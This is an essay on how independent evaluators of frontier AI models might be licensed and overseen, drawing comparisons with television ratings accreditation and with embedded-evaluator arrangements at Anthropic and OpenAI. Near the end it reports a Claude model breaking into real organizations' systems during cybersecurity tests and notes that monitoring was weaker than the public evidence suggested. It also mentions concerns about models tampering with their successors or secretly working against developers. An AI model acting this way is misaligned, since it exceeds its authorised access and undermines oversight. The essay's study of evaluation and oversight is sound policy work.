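From 2028, Illinois will require the largest AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year, but it has no system for approving auditors. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires the auditor to have "demonstrated competence" and experience working with technical experts in the safety of advanced models. But the law does not specify who decides whether an auditor qualifies, as Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) point out in *Key Institutional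 Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, complained that the law "describes a profession that does not exist."

The main federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which a House Republican and a House Democrat introduced on July 23, 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in committee. A new Commerce Department official would license IVOs, and each very large developer would have to hire one to assess it at least every six months. "Very large" means more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development over three years. In June, the two members had circulated a broader draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, under which the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would have issued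 the licenses. Industry critics called that draft's auditing regime "aggressive," according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

Three other sets of rules come from outside American legislatures. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for firms that certify AI management systems, which are a company's policies and procedures for handling AI. Developers that sign the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to using qualified outside evaluators for their riskiest models, with some exceptions. AEF-1, a voluntary standard from a group of evaluation organizations called the AI Evaluator Forum, is not a license but sets minimum conditions of independence, access and transparency for an evaluation.

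| Rule | Who approves the evaluator | Main criteria | How the evaluator loses approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Government Operations Agency | Expertise, qualified staff, independence, control of conflicts | The agency must consider misstatements, poor records, conflicts and security lapses, among other grounds |
| California AB 1405 | The same agency, through a register | Required information and a fee | Any violation, after notice and a chance to correct or contest it |
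| Illinois SB 315 | No body named; the developer hires the auditor | Competence and no financial interest in the developer | No approval to lose |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | An under secretary of commerce | Independence from the AI industry and an adequate plan for assessments | Revocation is mandatory if, for example, its methods become obsolete |
| Ohio HB 628 (proposed) | State attorney general | Independence and sufficiently rigorous methods | Loss of independence, or obsolete methods |
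| ISO/IEC 42006 | Usually a national accreditation body | Competence and impartiality as a certifier | The accreditation body withdraws it |
| EU code of practice | The developer chooses | Relevant expertise, technical skill and information security | No approval to lose |

### Following a plan and having a good one

The Illinois audit mainly tests whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, which includes following the safety framework it wrote for itself. Harris's subcommittee asked much the same question about ratings firms in 1963. The question is useful, since several firms fell short, but a developer could pass by faithfully following a weak framework.

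The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require large developers to undergo a similar compliance audit, which an unlicensed auditor could perform. For very large developers, it would add the assessment by a licensed IVO, which would have to judge whether the framework and safeguards are adequate. The bill defines adequate to mean that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of each.

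No accepted method exists for that calculation, so two IVOs might follow their approved plans exactly and still reach opposite results. Suppose a model will bring $1 billion in benefits a year and a disaster would cost $10 trillion. If one IVO puts the yearly chance of disaster at 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is $10 billion a year and the model fails. If the other puts it at 1 in 100,000, the expected loss is $100 million a year and the model passes.

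The bill would nevertheless require the government to find "every element" of an applicant's plan adequate before issuing a license. SB 813 requires less. Applicants must show the agency their methods, but the minimum criteria cover risk assessment, staff, conflicts and independence, and do not expressly require proof that the methods work. California's designation will therefore be easier to grant honestly, though customers may assume it means more than it does. The MRC's process was stricter than the one in either state law, but it still accredited a Nielsen service whose model overestimated viewers' ages.

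Kalkar and colleagues suggest separating what evaluators can already measure reliably from what they can't. A standards body would require approved methods for the first group, and evaluators would have to disclose when a question had no validated method. The paper cites fields where regulators already demand evidence that methods are valid. Drug companies must show that their laboratory procedures suit their purpose, and the US nuclear regulator's guidance has companies compare computer models of reactor accidents with experimental data.

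No comparable data exists on AI catastrophes, but it can be collected on some of the steps leading to one. An evaluator can show that its attack test finds weaknesses researchers planted in a safeguard, but it can't validate its estimate of the risk of a disaster in the same way. An approval should therefore cover the test without implying anything about the estimate.

### Should approval attach to the organization, the person or the method?

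Some requirements only make sense for a whole organization. If an evaluator stores secrets carelessly, every client is at risk, whichever team did the work. Requirements about ownership, funding and control also need to cover the whole organization. SB 813 and the FRONTIER Act both provide for approving organizations, which is the right approach for these requirements.

An organization that is skilled at one kind of evaluation is not necessarily skilled at another. Kalkar and colleagues want designation to cover defined categories of work. In their example, a firm qualified to evaluate AI tutors in classrooms should not automatically be allowed to assess whether a model can carry out cyberattacks. Brundage and colleagues similarly propose an accreditation program with tiers and endorsements for specialties.

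The ratings record supports going further and accrediting each service separately, since Nielsen's meter passed in some cities and failed in others. If the MRC had approved Nielsen as a company, it would have had to either punish every service or overlook the bad ones. Accreditation bodies for testing laboratories already combine the two levels by examining the whole laboratory but listing the particular tests for which it is accredited.

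Kalkar and colleagues propose a professional credential for individual evaluators that holders would have to renew, as privacy professionals do every two years. They also want proficiency tests like those in forensic science, with some hidden among evaluators' ordinary cases. A test for AI evaluators might give them a model with a planted flaw and check whether they find it.

Testing evaluators with planted flaws would measure results rather than paperwork, but it would need many trials to be informative. An evaluator who finds all five planted flaws might still have a true detection rate as low as 55%, at the 95% confidence level. An evaluator who is good at finding planted flaws may also miss kinds that nobody thought to plant.

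Individual credentials would also have done little to prevent Nielsen's worst failures, which probably came from company decisions rather than a lack of skill. Credentials could narrow the field as well. Kalkar and colleagues report that there are few qualified evaluators, that many of them work for AI companies as staff or contractors, and that they may share the same views about risk. If that group writes the exam, candidates could have to accept its assumptions to enter the profession.

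### What happens when an evaluator changes its tools?

Suppose an evaluator tests whether a model can break into computer systems. With basic tools, the model completes 30 of 100 tasks. The evaluator then gives it web search and a program for finding errors in code, and the model completes 50. The developer has promised stronger safeguards for any model that scores above 40.

Chance does not explain the 20-point increase. Suppose the model completes 24 tasks only with the new tools and four only with the old ones. Because both runs use the same 100 tasks, the standard error of the difference is √(24 + 4 − 20²/100) / 100, or about 5 percentage points, so the 95% interval for the increase is about 10 to 30 points. But the model has not changed, so a reader who compares its score of 50 with the 25 last year's model scored with the old tools will overestimate progress.

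Adding a fixed 20 points to old scores wouldn't fix this. Last year's model might score 45 with the new tools, and the gap between the two models would still be 5 points. Or it might use the tools so poorly that it scores 27, and the gap would be 23 points. The evaluator has to rerun the old model to find out.

The next table compares what three kinds of rules would require. The last column applies the MRC's rules for ratings services to an AI test.

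| | Designation under SB 813 | License under the FRONTIER Act | Service-level accreditation on the MRC's pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | A yearly report to the agency and legislature | A report to the government and developer within seven days, if an earlier finding of adequate safety no longer holds | Advance notice to all users if the change could significantly affect results |
| Impact data | None required | A description of methods in each report | An estimate of how much the change affects scores |
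| Parallel runs | None required | None required, though the government can order a new assessment to reproduce findings | Strong encouragement to keep the old service until the new one wins accreditation |
| Review of the change | None required | The evaluator may lose its license if it departs from its plan in a way that impairs its work | A new review of any material change |

Under SB 813, an evaluator that changed its tools the day after filing its annual report could wait almost a year to tell the state. AB 1405 gives auditors 90 days to correct published information that has become materially inaccurate, but that information is a general description of procedures, which might still be accurate after the change. Neither law requires the evaluator to tell the people who rely on its scores about the change.

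The seven-day rule in the federal bill would do the most for safety here. If the IVO had called the developer's safeguards adequate because the model scored 30, the score of 50 could invalidate that finding, and the IVO would have to report this within a week of concluding that the finding was invalid. The rule would not help someone comparing models, though, because it covers safety findings, not scores.

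Service-level accreditation would cover both uses. The evaluator would give the new method a version number and publish the current model's scores under both versions. It would also run several earlier models with the new tools. With three earlier models, the total would be 500 task attempts, compared with 100 to test the current model once. Developers would also have to keep the old models available. The extra testing would be expensive for a small evaluator, so it makes sense to require it only for changes likely to move scores by more than the margin of error.

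The reviewer would also have to judge whether the new score is a better measure. Suppose the records of the 24 newly completed tasks show that in 12 of them the model found a published solution on the web, which it couldn't do against a real target. If the evaluator counts those 12 as failures, the model scores 38%, below the developer's threshold. If the evaluator drops them from the test, the model completed 38 of 88 tasks, or 43%, which is above the threshold. An auditor who checked only whether the evaluator had followed its written procedure would miss this problem.

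It would be dangerous for AI evaluators to copy the MRC's practice of keeping an old service until the new one is accredited. The practice protects broadcasters and advertisers from sudden price changes, but when a new method raises a score on a test of dangerous abilities, the higher score may be a warning, and nobody should have to wait months for it. The evaluator should report it at once and mark it as provisional. A change that lowers scores should wait until the review is finished, because a developer could use the lower score to justify removing safeguards.

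Advance notice also needs limits, because the developer would be one of the users receiving it and could train the model for the new test. Users can interpret the results if they know which kinds of tools have changed and how much scores moved, so the tasks can stay secret.

### Voluntary or compulsory?

The accreditation system for ratings was voluntary, so a firm like Conlan Associates, which could not prove that it had done its surveys, had no reason to apply. The system also had little effect on Nielsen's sales.

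California's two laws deal with different parts of this problem. The compulsory register deals with firms like Conlan, since an auditor that invents its results can no longer stay out of the system. Anyone can report misconduct, and the agency can investigate and remove the auditor. Voluntary designation suits an established evaluator that wants to prove its quality. But the register leaves a gap for licensed accounting firms, and large ones may well do much of the auditing. If the agency decides that a licensed firm in good standing has broken the law, it passes the case to the state accountancy board, which investigates under its own procedures.

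Customers may mistake compulsory registration for a mark of quality. AB 1405 requires auditors to display their registration number in all advertising for covered audits. The agency's website must say that registration is not an endorsement, but the law does not require the advertisements to say so. The MRC had the same problem with applicants, and it limits what they may say in their marketing.

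A compulsory license has more force than either. Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO that lost its license could no longer do the assessments that developers are required to buy, so it would immediately lose business. But the ratings record is a reason for caution about licensing, because the FAIR Ratings Act would have delayed New York's new meters by months, and India's registration rules stopped television ratings altogether.

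The FRONTIER Act mostly avoids this because it controls who may perform a required assessment, not who may publish a test. A university or a rival evaluator could still report that a model is dangerous without anyone's approval. This also makes the bill easier to defend under the First Amendment than a ban on unapproved publication, the kind of rule Arbitron fought in court. A state that wants compulsory licensing should keep the same distinction.

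Illinois has the opposite problem, because its audits become mandatory on a fixed date whether or not there are enough competent auditors. The federal bill would start the requirement a year after the government licenses the first IVO that has room for clients.

### Is it too early for standards?

BSA argued that a state framework for IVOs "remains premature," even after California's August amendments. BSA represents software companies, which would rather avoid separate rules in every state, but its concern about timing is serious because AI testing methods change quickly. A standard written today could require evaluators to keep using a test that every new model passes.

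In audience measurement, the wording of a standard has mattered more than its date. The MRC's standards date from 1964 and have lasted, with revisions, partly because they set no fixed thresholds. More specific rules can lead to litigation, as India's rule on landing pages did.

California's final text leaves most of the details open. The agency must consider existing standards and review its criteria regularly, and AB 1405 directs auditors to follow widely recognized standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available." This is flexible, but where no such standard exists, the auditor must choose its own. SB 813 also requires working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies to advise on the criteria. These engineers understand the technology, but they work for the companies that evaluators will assess.

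Kalkar and colleagues recommend that an overseer start with what it can check now (technical expertise, knowledge of the relevant field and documented quality controls) and require validated methods as they appear. They would adjust the requirements to an evaluator's size, so a small firm might need only detailed protocols and declarations of conflicts, not a compliance department. The plan's weakness is that the first approvals would rest almost entirely on qualifications and procedures. If the overseer uses the same word for those approvals as for later, stricter ones, few customers will notice the difference.

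Approval should therefore carry a date and a description of what the overseer checked. Brundage and colleagues apply a similar idea to audits, with four "AI Assurance Levels" that show how much confidence an audit deserves. Auditors rely heavily on information from the company at the lower levels and can rule out significant deception by it at the highest. Brundage and colleagues treat the first level as the best current practice and say the top two are not yet feasible. Nielsen's customers would have learned more from a graded label like this in 2025 than they did from "accredited".

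Expiry matters as much as grading. Brundage and colleagues want each audit finding to list its assumptions and to lapse automatically when one of them stops being true. In the example of the changed tools, the finding that the model was below the threshold assumed that it had only the basic tools. The finding would lapse as soon as customers could connect the model to better ones, without anyone having to prove the original audit wrong.

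The federal bill is harsher about change, requiring the government to revoke an IVO's license if technology has made its methods obsolete. This prevents an evaluator from relying on an old approval, but a sudden revocation could leave developers without an assessor. Withdrawing approval for the outdated test and giving the evaluator a deadline to replace it would be more practical.

### Could certification make one evaluator dominant?

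Nielsen was dominant before accreditation existed, though the cost of audits now probably helps to protect it from new rivals.

AI needs a single measurer less than advertising does, but the law could create that need. Under the FRONTIER Act, the one-year countdown begins when the government licenses the first IVO with capacity for clients. If the second license takes much longer, every very large developer will have to hire the same firm. That firm would gain experience, income and familiarity with each company's systems before anyone could compete. Starting the countdown only after several independent IVOs had licenses would reduce this risk, but a slow licensing office could then delay the assessments indefinitely.

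The bill provides some protection. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programs for Congress, would report every year on the number of IVOs, their capacity and barriers to entry. An IVO could also hire specialist subcontractors, so a small group skilled in testing for biological risks could take part without building a full auditing firm. But the subcontractor would depend on the larger firm for work. Separate approval for particular kinds of tests would let specialists build their own reputations.

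A shortage of evaluators would weaken the overseer too. If two IVOs assessed all the largest developers, the government might hesitate to revoke either license, much as the MRC hesitates to suspend a major ratings service. Kalkar and colleagues propose milder penalties that would be easier to use. An evaluator would have to correct minor faults by a deadline and pay for new analysis if its conclusions were unsupported. After serious or repeated faults, it could not take new assignments while the overseer reviewed its designation.

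A single dominant method could be as harmful as a single dominant firm. If an overseer required every evaluator to use the same benchmark, results would be easy to compare, but developers would have a single target to train for. Evaluators using that benchmark would also miss the same problems, whereas SRI's telephone surveys could reveal errors in Nielsen's meters. An AI overseer could require some common tests so that results can be compared, and let evaluators design the rest.

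### Who should oversee the evaluators?

Raji, Xu, Honigsberg and Ho addressed this question in *Outsider Oversight* (2022), before most of the current laws were passed. They compared audit systems in finance, health and environmental regulation, and concluded that audits alone were unlikely to make AI developers accountable. Their proposals included a national system for reporting AI incidents and a board to oversee and accredit auditors. Incident reports can help such a board by showing which systems need an audit and whether an earlier audit missed something. The MRC gets similar information from its members, who complain when ratings look wrong, but most people affected by an AI system have no similar way to report problems.

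Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the firms that audit American public companies. The new body would have more authority than the MRC because the government would approve its standards, and as a nonprofit it should work faster than a government agency. The proposal focuses on the most advanced developers and includes the AI systems that those companies use only internally.

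Kalkar and colleagues object to centering the system on advanced developers and on catastrophes. Employers, schools and hospitals use AI too, and the same model may need an outside evaluation when it screens job applicants but not when it drafts emails. All four authors belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, so they have an interest in a broad market for evaluation. Many of Brundage's coauthors likewise have an interest in audits of advanced developers. Despite this disagreement, one overseer could accommodate both positions if it approved evaluators for specific kinds of work.

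Kalkar and colleagues also divide the work among more institutions. One body would designate evaluators and check their work, but would not conduct evaluations itself. Others would write standards, test whether methods are valid, certify individuals and settle disputes. The MRC writes the standards, chooses the auditors and makes the final decision itself. Dividing the work would make it harder for one group to control the whole system, but it would also require many experts. Kalkar and colleagues say that qualified evaluators are scarce and that the institutions to accredit them do not yet exist. A new system could reasonably begin with two bodies, one to approve evaluators and another to test methods, because an overseer that has endorsed a method has a reason to defend it.

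A further objection is that the overseer might only check paperwork. For AI, it could also rerun part of the test. Kalkar and colleagues would have the overseer review some evaluations chosen at random, some that are especially important, and some that drew credible complaints, as the PCAOB does with financial audits. Random selection matters because evaluators would otherwise know which work to do carefully. If the overseer picked 10% of evaluations at random, an evaluator that cut corners on 20 of them would have an 88% chance of having at least one of those 20 reviewed.

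That would take staff and money. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* criticizes the federal bill on this point. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* welcomes the bill's plan to have private specialists do the testing while the government sets the licensing criteria and steps in only when a catastrophe is imminent. But the government can rely on these specialists only if it can tell good ones from bad ones, so it will need its own experts. This is more important because the bill shields licensed IVOs from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes, which leaves the license as the main way to discipline them.

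Critics could also object that government control invites political interference. India's ministry halted news ratings because it disliked the coverage, and an American administration might threaten the license of an IVO that criticized a favored company. Kalkar and colleagues suggest it may be wise to protect the overseer from political and budgetary pressure. The nonprofit that accredits American engineering degrees, which they offer as a precedent, uses expert reviewers, published criteria and formal appeals.

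A private body raises the problem of who chooses its board. The MRC's voters have a financial stake in the ratings, and voters from the AI industry would have a similar stake in evaluations. Developers could vote against their toughest critics, and established evaluators could vote to keep out new competitors. The people who decide on accreditation should therefore neither sell evaluations nor need to pass one. Developers and evaluators have knowledge the overseer needs, but they can provide it as advisers, as the ratings firms do when they answer the MRC's audit committee.

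## Who gets to see a measurer's data?

An overseer needs to see an evaluator's records to judge it. The evaluator, in turn, needs to see the AI system and often the company behind it. Customers and rival evaluators want the data behind a published score, and the public wants the findings. Granting one of these four kinds of access doesn't guarantee the others. The MRC's auditors see nearly everything inside a ratings service, but almost none of their findings reach the public. Six METR employees now work inside Anthropic, but no accreditor yet checks METR's records.

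### The MRC's bargain

A ratings firm that applies for accreditation opens its methods to auditors and discloses many of them to customers. In return, the MRC keeps the audit report confidential, and its members must sign a nondisclosure agreement before reading it. Ivie told Congress in 2009 that specific findings become public only if the ratings firm, the MRC and the accounting firm all agree. Otherwise, the MRC can announce only that it has granted, denied, suspended or withdrawn accreditation.

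Confidentiality protects patented methods and probably makes firms more candid. Nielsen preferred to hide its weaknesses from investigators in the 1960s, and a firm like that has more reason to discuss its faults with auditors who can't publish what they learn. The audits can also improve a service even if nobody outside reads them. Ivie called them "a powerful spur" to careful work, because a ratings firm's staff know that an accountant may check it.

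Broadcasters and advertising agencies can read an audit report, although the public can't. The ratings firm doesn't choose which broadcasters and agencies sit on the committee. Because the two groups have opposing interests, if an auditor overlooks an error that favors one side, somebody on the other side has a reason to ask about it.

Everyone else has to trust the committee, as outsiders did when it approved the service that used Nielsen's flawed age model. Some of the secrecy also seems unnecessary. Ivie's public testimony included some of the PPM panel charts that the audit committee had considered, and they revealed no patented technique.

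### Why panel homes stay secret

The list of panel homes is the most sensitive record a ratings firm keeps. The tampering allegations in India show why, but a station could also mail a contest only to the homes on the list, without bribing anyone. Its rating would rise although its real audience had barely changed.

Removing names and addresses from the data does not always keep households anonymous. In a local panel of 150 homes, only one family in a given neighborhood may have five members and a grandmother over 80. Anyone who knows that family could pick out its record.

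Customers still have good reasons to want records for individual homes. Suppose two programs each have a rating of 10 and an advertiser buys time on both. The ads reach 10% of homes if the same homes watch both programs, and 20% if no home watches both. Which figure is closer to the truth can't be determined from the ratings alone. A ratings firm can answer the question without revealing the list, either by supplying coded records with few personal details or by running the calculation itself.

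Auditors, however, do need the list. An auditor who can't trace a record to a real household can't rule out invented surveys, which investigators suspected at Conlan Associates.

### Data as a source of market power

A panel takes years and a lot of money to build, so its owner can decide who else gets to compete. This worried the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) when Nielsen agreed to buy Arbitron for $1.26 billion. Both companies were developing national ratings that would cover the same audience across television, computers and other devices. In a September 2013 complaint, the FTC alleged that the purchase would eliminate future competition in that business.

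The FTC allowed Nielsen to buy Arbitron on condition that it license Arbitron's audience data and related technology to a competitor for at least eight years. Comscore became the licensee. Commissioner Joshua Wright dissented because he doubted the agency could predict competition in a market that did not yet exist.

A license like this makes it cheaper to enter the market, but the new competitor depends on the dominant firm's panel. If the panel has too few young adults, both companies' ratings will have the same error, so customers get a second product but no independent check on the first. CIMM's estimate of Nielsen's share suggests that the license also did not end the company's dominance of national television ratings.

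Cumulus Media, which owns radio stations and the Westwood One network, sued Nielsen in October 2025 in a federal court in New York. Cumulus alleged that Nielsen would sell it complete national radio ratings only if it also bought Nielsen's local ratings in the markets where it owned stations. Antitrust lawyers call this tying. Suppose a rival offers local ratings in one city for $60,000 and Nielsen charges $100,000. A broadcaster that switched would save $40,000, but under the tie it would also lose the complete national data it needs to sell network advertising. The rival might therefore lose the business even if it offered its ratings for free.

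The judge issued a preliminary injunction against the policy in December 2025, and Nielsen appealed. The injunction means the judge thought Cumulus was likely to win, not that Cumulus had proved its case.

AI evaluators that sell detailed results to developers, as Arena does, could use those results in a similar way. An accreditor could require an evaluator to offer them to every developer on the same terms, and forbid it to require developers to buy one product in order to get another.

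### Who collected the number?

Advertisers on YouTube can get reports from outside measurement companies, but those companies don't necessarily collect the data. In *Responses to inquiries with the Media Rating Council*, published by the research firm Adalytics, Pinelli describes the arrangement the MRC audits in such cases. Google measures activity on YouTube and passes the data to firms such as DoubleVerify, which do their own calculations and report the results. The MRC's accreditation letters call this "independent third-party calculation and reporting," and the MRC does not regard it as direct independent measurement.

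The difference matters when the supplied data are incomplete. Suppose Google's records list 1 million showings of an ad, 800,000 of which appeared on screen long enough to count as viewable. An outside firm will correctly calculate a viewable rate of 80% from these records. If the records omit another 200,000 showings that nobody could see, the true rate is 67%, and the firm cannot discover this from the records.

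The MRC therefore audits both how Google measures, processes and transmits the data and how the outside firm handles what it receives. But each audit has a narrow scope. According to Pinelli, the audits of data passed to outside firms covered only YouTube, and not the other websites and apps where Google places video ads. Google's own accreditation for brand safety on YouTube left out live streams and children's content, and the MRC had not accredited any outside firm for brand safety on Google. An advertiser who saw only the words "accredited" and "YouTube" could easily have assumed that the accreditation covered more than it did. Pinelli conceded that the MRC needed to be more explicit in public about such exclusions.

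An AI evaluator that works from a developer's records has the same weakness, even if the developer is trying to be helpful. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests, which are records of everything a model did during a test, and found three cases in which a Claude model had broken into a real organization's systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed another set of transcripts, which contained a fourth case. The company noticed those transcripts in August while assembling material for METR. It then screened roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

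An evaluator that received only the first 141,000 transcripts could have analyzed them perfectly and still missed the fourth case. Evaluators therefore need an inventory of all relevant records, so they can choose which to examine and ask about gaps. The episode also supports Ivie's point about audits, since Anthropic found its own mistake while preparing to show its records to someone else.

### Working inside the company

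An embedded evaluator is an outside evaluator who works inside an AI company with access close to an employee's. Until recently, evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a model can do harm inside the company long before then, for instance by tampering with its successor. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model. Apollo had an interest in the argument because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but nobody can find out what a company's monitors cover by testing a finished model from outside.

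METR had already tried a more limited form of access for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. A company could leave this pilot without any public announcement. That probably made it easier to recruit four competitors, but readers would not have known if a company with bad results had left. The MRC's pre-audit rules give less protection to an applicant that drops out.

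In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators employee-like access. Anthropic began in October with six people from METR. They have company equipment and desks, and can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams do, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions. But Anthropic can require METR to remove information in predefined categories, and it decides what falls into them.

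On November 16 OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations: METR, Apollo, the research group Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies models' internal workings. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes several of the terms. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models could secretly work against their developers. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so its role is closer to a consultant's.

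The next table shows what can stay unpublished under these arrangements and under three others.

| Arrangement | What can stay unpublished | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| MRC audit | Everything except the accreditation decision | The ratings firm, the MRC or the auditor, since all three must agree to release more |
| METR's October 2026 review of an Anthropic risk report | Any part of the review, or all of it | Anthropic |
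| METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic's research speed | Any non-public information | Anthropic |
| METR's team inside Anthropic | Information in predefined sensitive categories | Anthropic |
| Apollo's team inside OpenAI | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, and some of what employees say | OpenAI may request redactions, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable |

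Apollo's rule about employees is the most unusual. Apollo can't publish information from a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. There is a reasonable case for this, because an employee may be mistaken or know only part of the story. But it gives OpenAI some control over the kind of information that an evaluator can hear only from inside the company. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, but readers still won't learn what the information was.

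### Criticism of the terms

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argued in September that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR would have. Anthropic has compared embedded evaluators with the examiners who work inside large banks, but a bank can't remove its examiners. Gyges is right about METR's lack of authority, and no publication terms would fix it. Still, expelling METR after publicly announcing the arrangement would embarrass Anthropic, so the access is worth more than its legal status suggests. How much more it is worth will become clear only when METR reaches a conclusion that would seriously hurt the company.

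Mowshowitz welcomed OpenAI's agreements and thought it had chosen credible partners, but he did not think the terms provided the access its chief executive had promised. He also reported that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable. The limits on scope seem at least as important as the limits on publication. METR sets its own priorities within the training run that OpenAI selected, but this doesn't help it find a problem in a different run. An evaluator with a narrow assignment can honestly report that it found nothing wrong, and readers may take this as a verdict on the whole company.

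METR also now has confidential information from two competitors. Anthropic kept some of what METR learned out of a public report on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR protects such information mainly by limiting who knows what. *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. This protects the companies, but few METR staff can then check a colleague's conclusions about the most sensitive work. An accreditor would have to examine both the security and the internal review.

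### What the withheld evidence changed

Anthropic published a report in August 2026 on the risks from its models and gave METR a fuller internal version. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the company's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against people's intentions. Some examples that appeared only in the internal version led the reviewers to believe that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

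The reviewers' best guess was still that the risk had been low as of July, but they thought so mainly because the models' abilities were limited, rather than because the safeguards or training were good. Assurance based on limited abilities weakens with every improvement in the models, whereas assurance based on good monitoring might hold for a somewhat more capable system. Someone who read only the public report could have been right about the risk in July and still misjudged it for the following year.

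This review was done under older terms that let Anthropic veto it. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions while the company reviewed the text. That reflects well on how Anthropic used its power in this case, but it can't show how often companies use such powers, because readers may never learn that a vetoed review existed.

METR found another gap when it examined the August report's claims about AI speeding up Anthropic's research. The public version said that AI had made the work significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with METR's account of the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. From the private figures,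 METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

The public statement was accurate for that indicator, since a factor of 1.97 is less than 2, but it was misleading because readers would imagine a larger gap and much less doubt. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but said the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

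METR then made its own assessment of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions, say that Anthropic had removed material, and use a table to describe the important gaps. Most of the team thought Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Brinsa reports that they would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

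When an estimate is very uncertain, readers need to see the evidence behind it. In METR's main analysis, benchmark scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before. Other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, most of which fit the data about equally well, gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. METR's judgment also rested on material that outsiders can't see, and it acknowledged that readers had to rely on that judgment "much more than would be ideal."

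Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other labs speed up. The safety argument has some force, since anyone worried about fast AI progress should not want to spread instructions for making it faster. But Anthropic also profits from keeping the details secret, and only people who have seen them can tell how much of the secrecy is needed for safety.

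### Transcripts, results and test questions

An AI evaluator's overseer should be able to read any of the evaluator's transcripts, because a score alone can't show whether a model broke into a system by skill or found the answer on the web. The overseer would not have to read them all. If an evaluator had graded 3% of its transcripts wrongly, a random sample of 100 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of the errors.

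Evaluators can't safely publish every transcript, because some contain working instructions for an attack and others may include personal information or a company's code. Short excerpts can still be useful if the evaluator explains how it chose them, because a few striking examples may not be typical.

Item-level results show which tasks each model completed. They are easier to share because the evaluator can replace the tasks themselves with code numbers. Suppose one model completes 50 of 100 tasks and another completes 60. Calculated from the totals alone, the standard error of the 10-point difference is about 7 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. But if item-level results show that the second model completed 12 tasks the first failed, and failed only two the first completed, the standard error falls to √(12 + 2 − 10²/100) / 100, or about 3.6 points, and chance becomes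 an unlikely explanation. Customers need this information and can't get it from the totals, just as they can't work out the overlap between two programs' audiences from the size of each.

Secret test questions need the same protection as panel homes. Suppose a model can answer 50 of a test's 100 questions, including 10 of the 20 that leak. After the leak it may answer all 20, which would raise its score from 50 to 60 without any improvement in its ability. An evaluator can look for signs of a leak by comparing the model's results on old questions with its results on newly written ones of similar difficulty.

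An evaluator can't easily keep its questions secret from the developer when it tests a model through the developer's online service, because the developer's computers receive every question. Nielsen, by contrast, could count CBS's viewers without sending the network a list of its panel homes. Unless the evaluator can run the model on computers it controls, it has to trust the developer's promise not to save the questions or train on them. An overseer should check which arrangement the evaluator used.

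Rival evaluators also need access to repeat a test. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, said this may require the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. She also pointed out that the software around a model affects its results, so a second evaluator needs to know which software the first one used.

### Would tiers work better than secrecy?

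The MRC has two main levels of access to audit findings, one for its members and one for everyone else. A tiered system for AI would have more levels. METR has suggested that companies could share some information about risks with governments, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries instead of publishing it, according to PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*. The tiers for an evaluator's records might look like this.

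| Material | The overseer | A second evaluator, in confidence | The public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | All of them | A random sample, and any behind a disputed finding | Excerpts, with an account of how the evaluator chose them |
| Item-level results | All of them | All of them | Coded results, where these reveal nothing dangerous |
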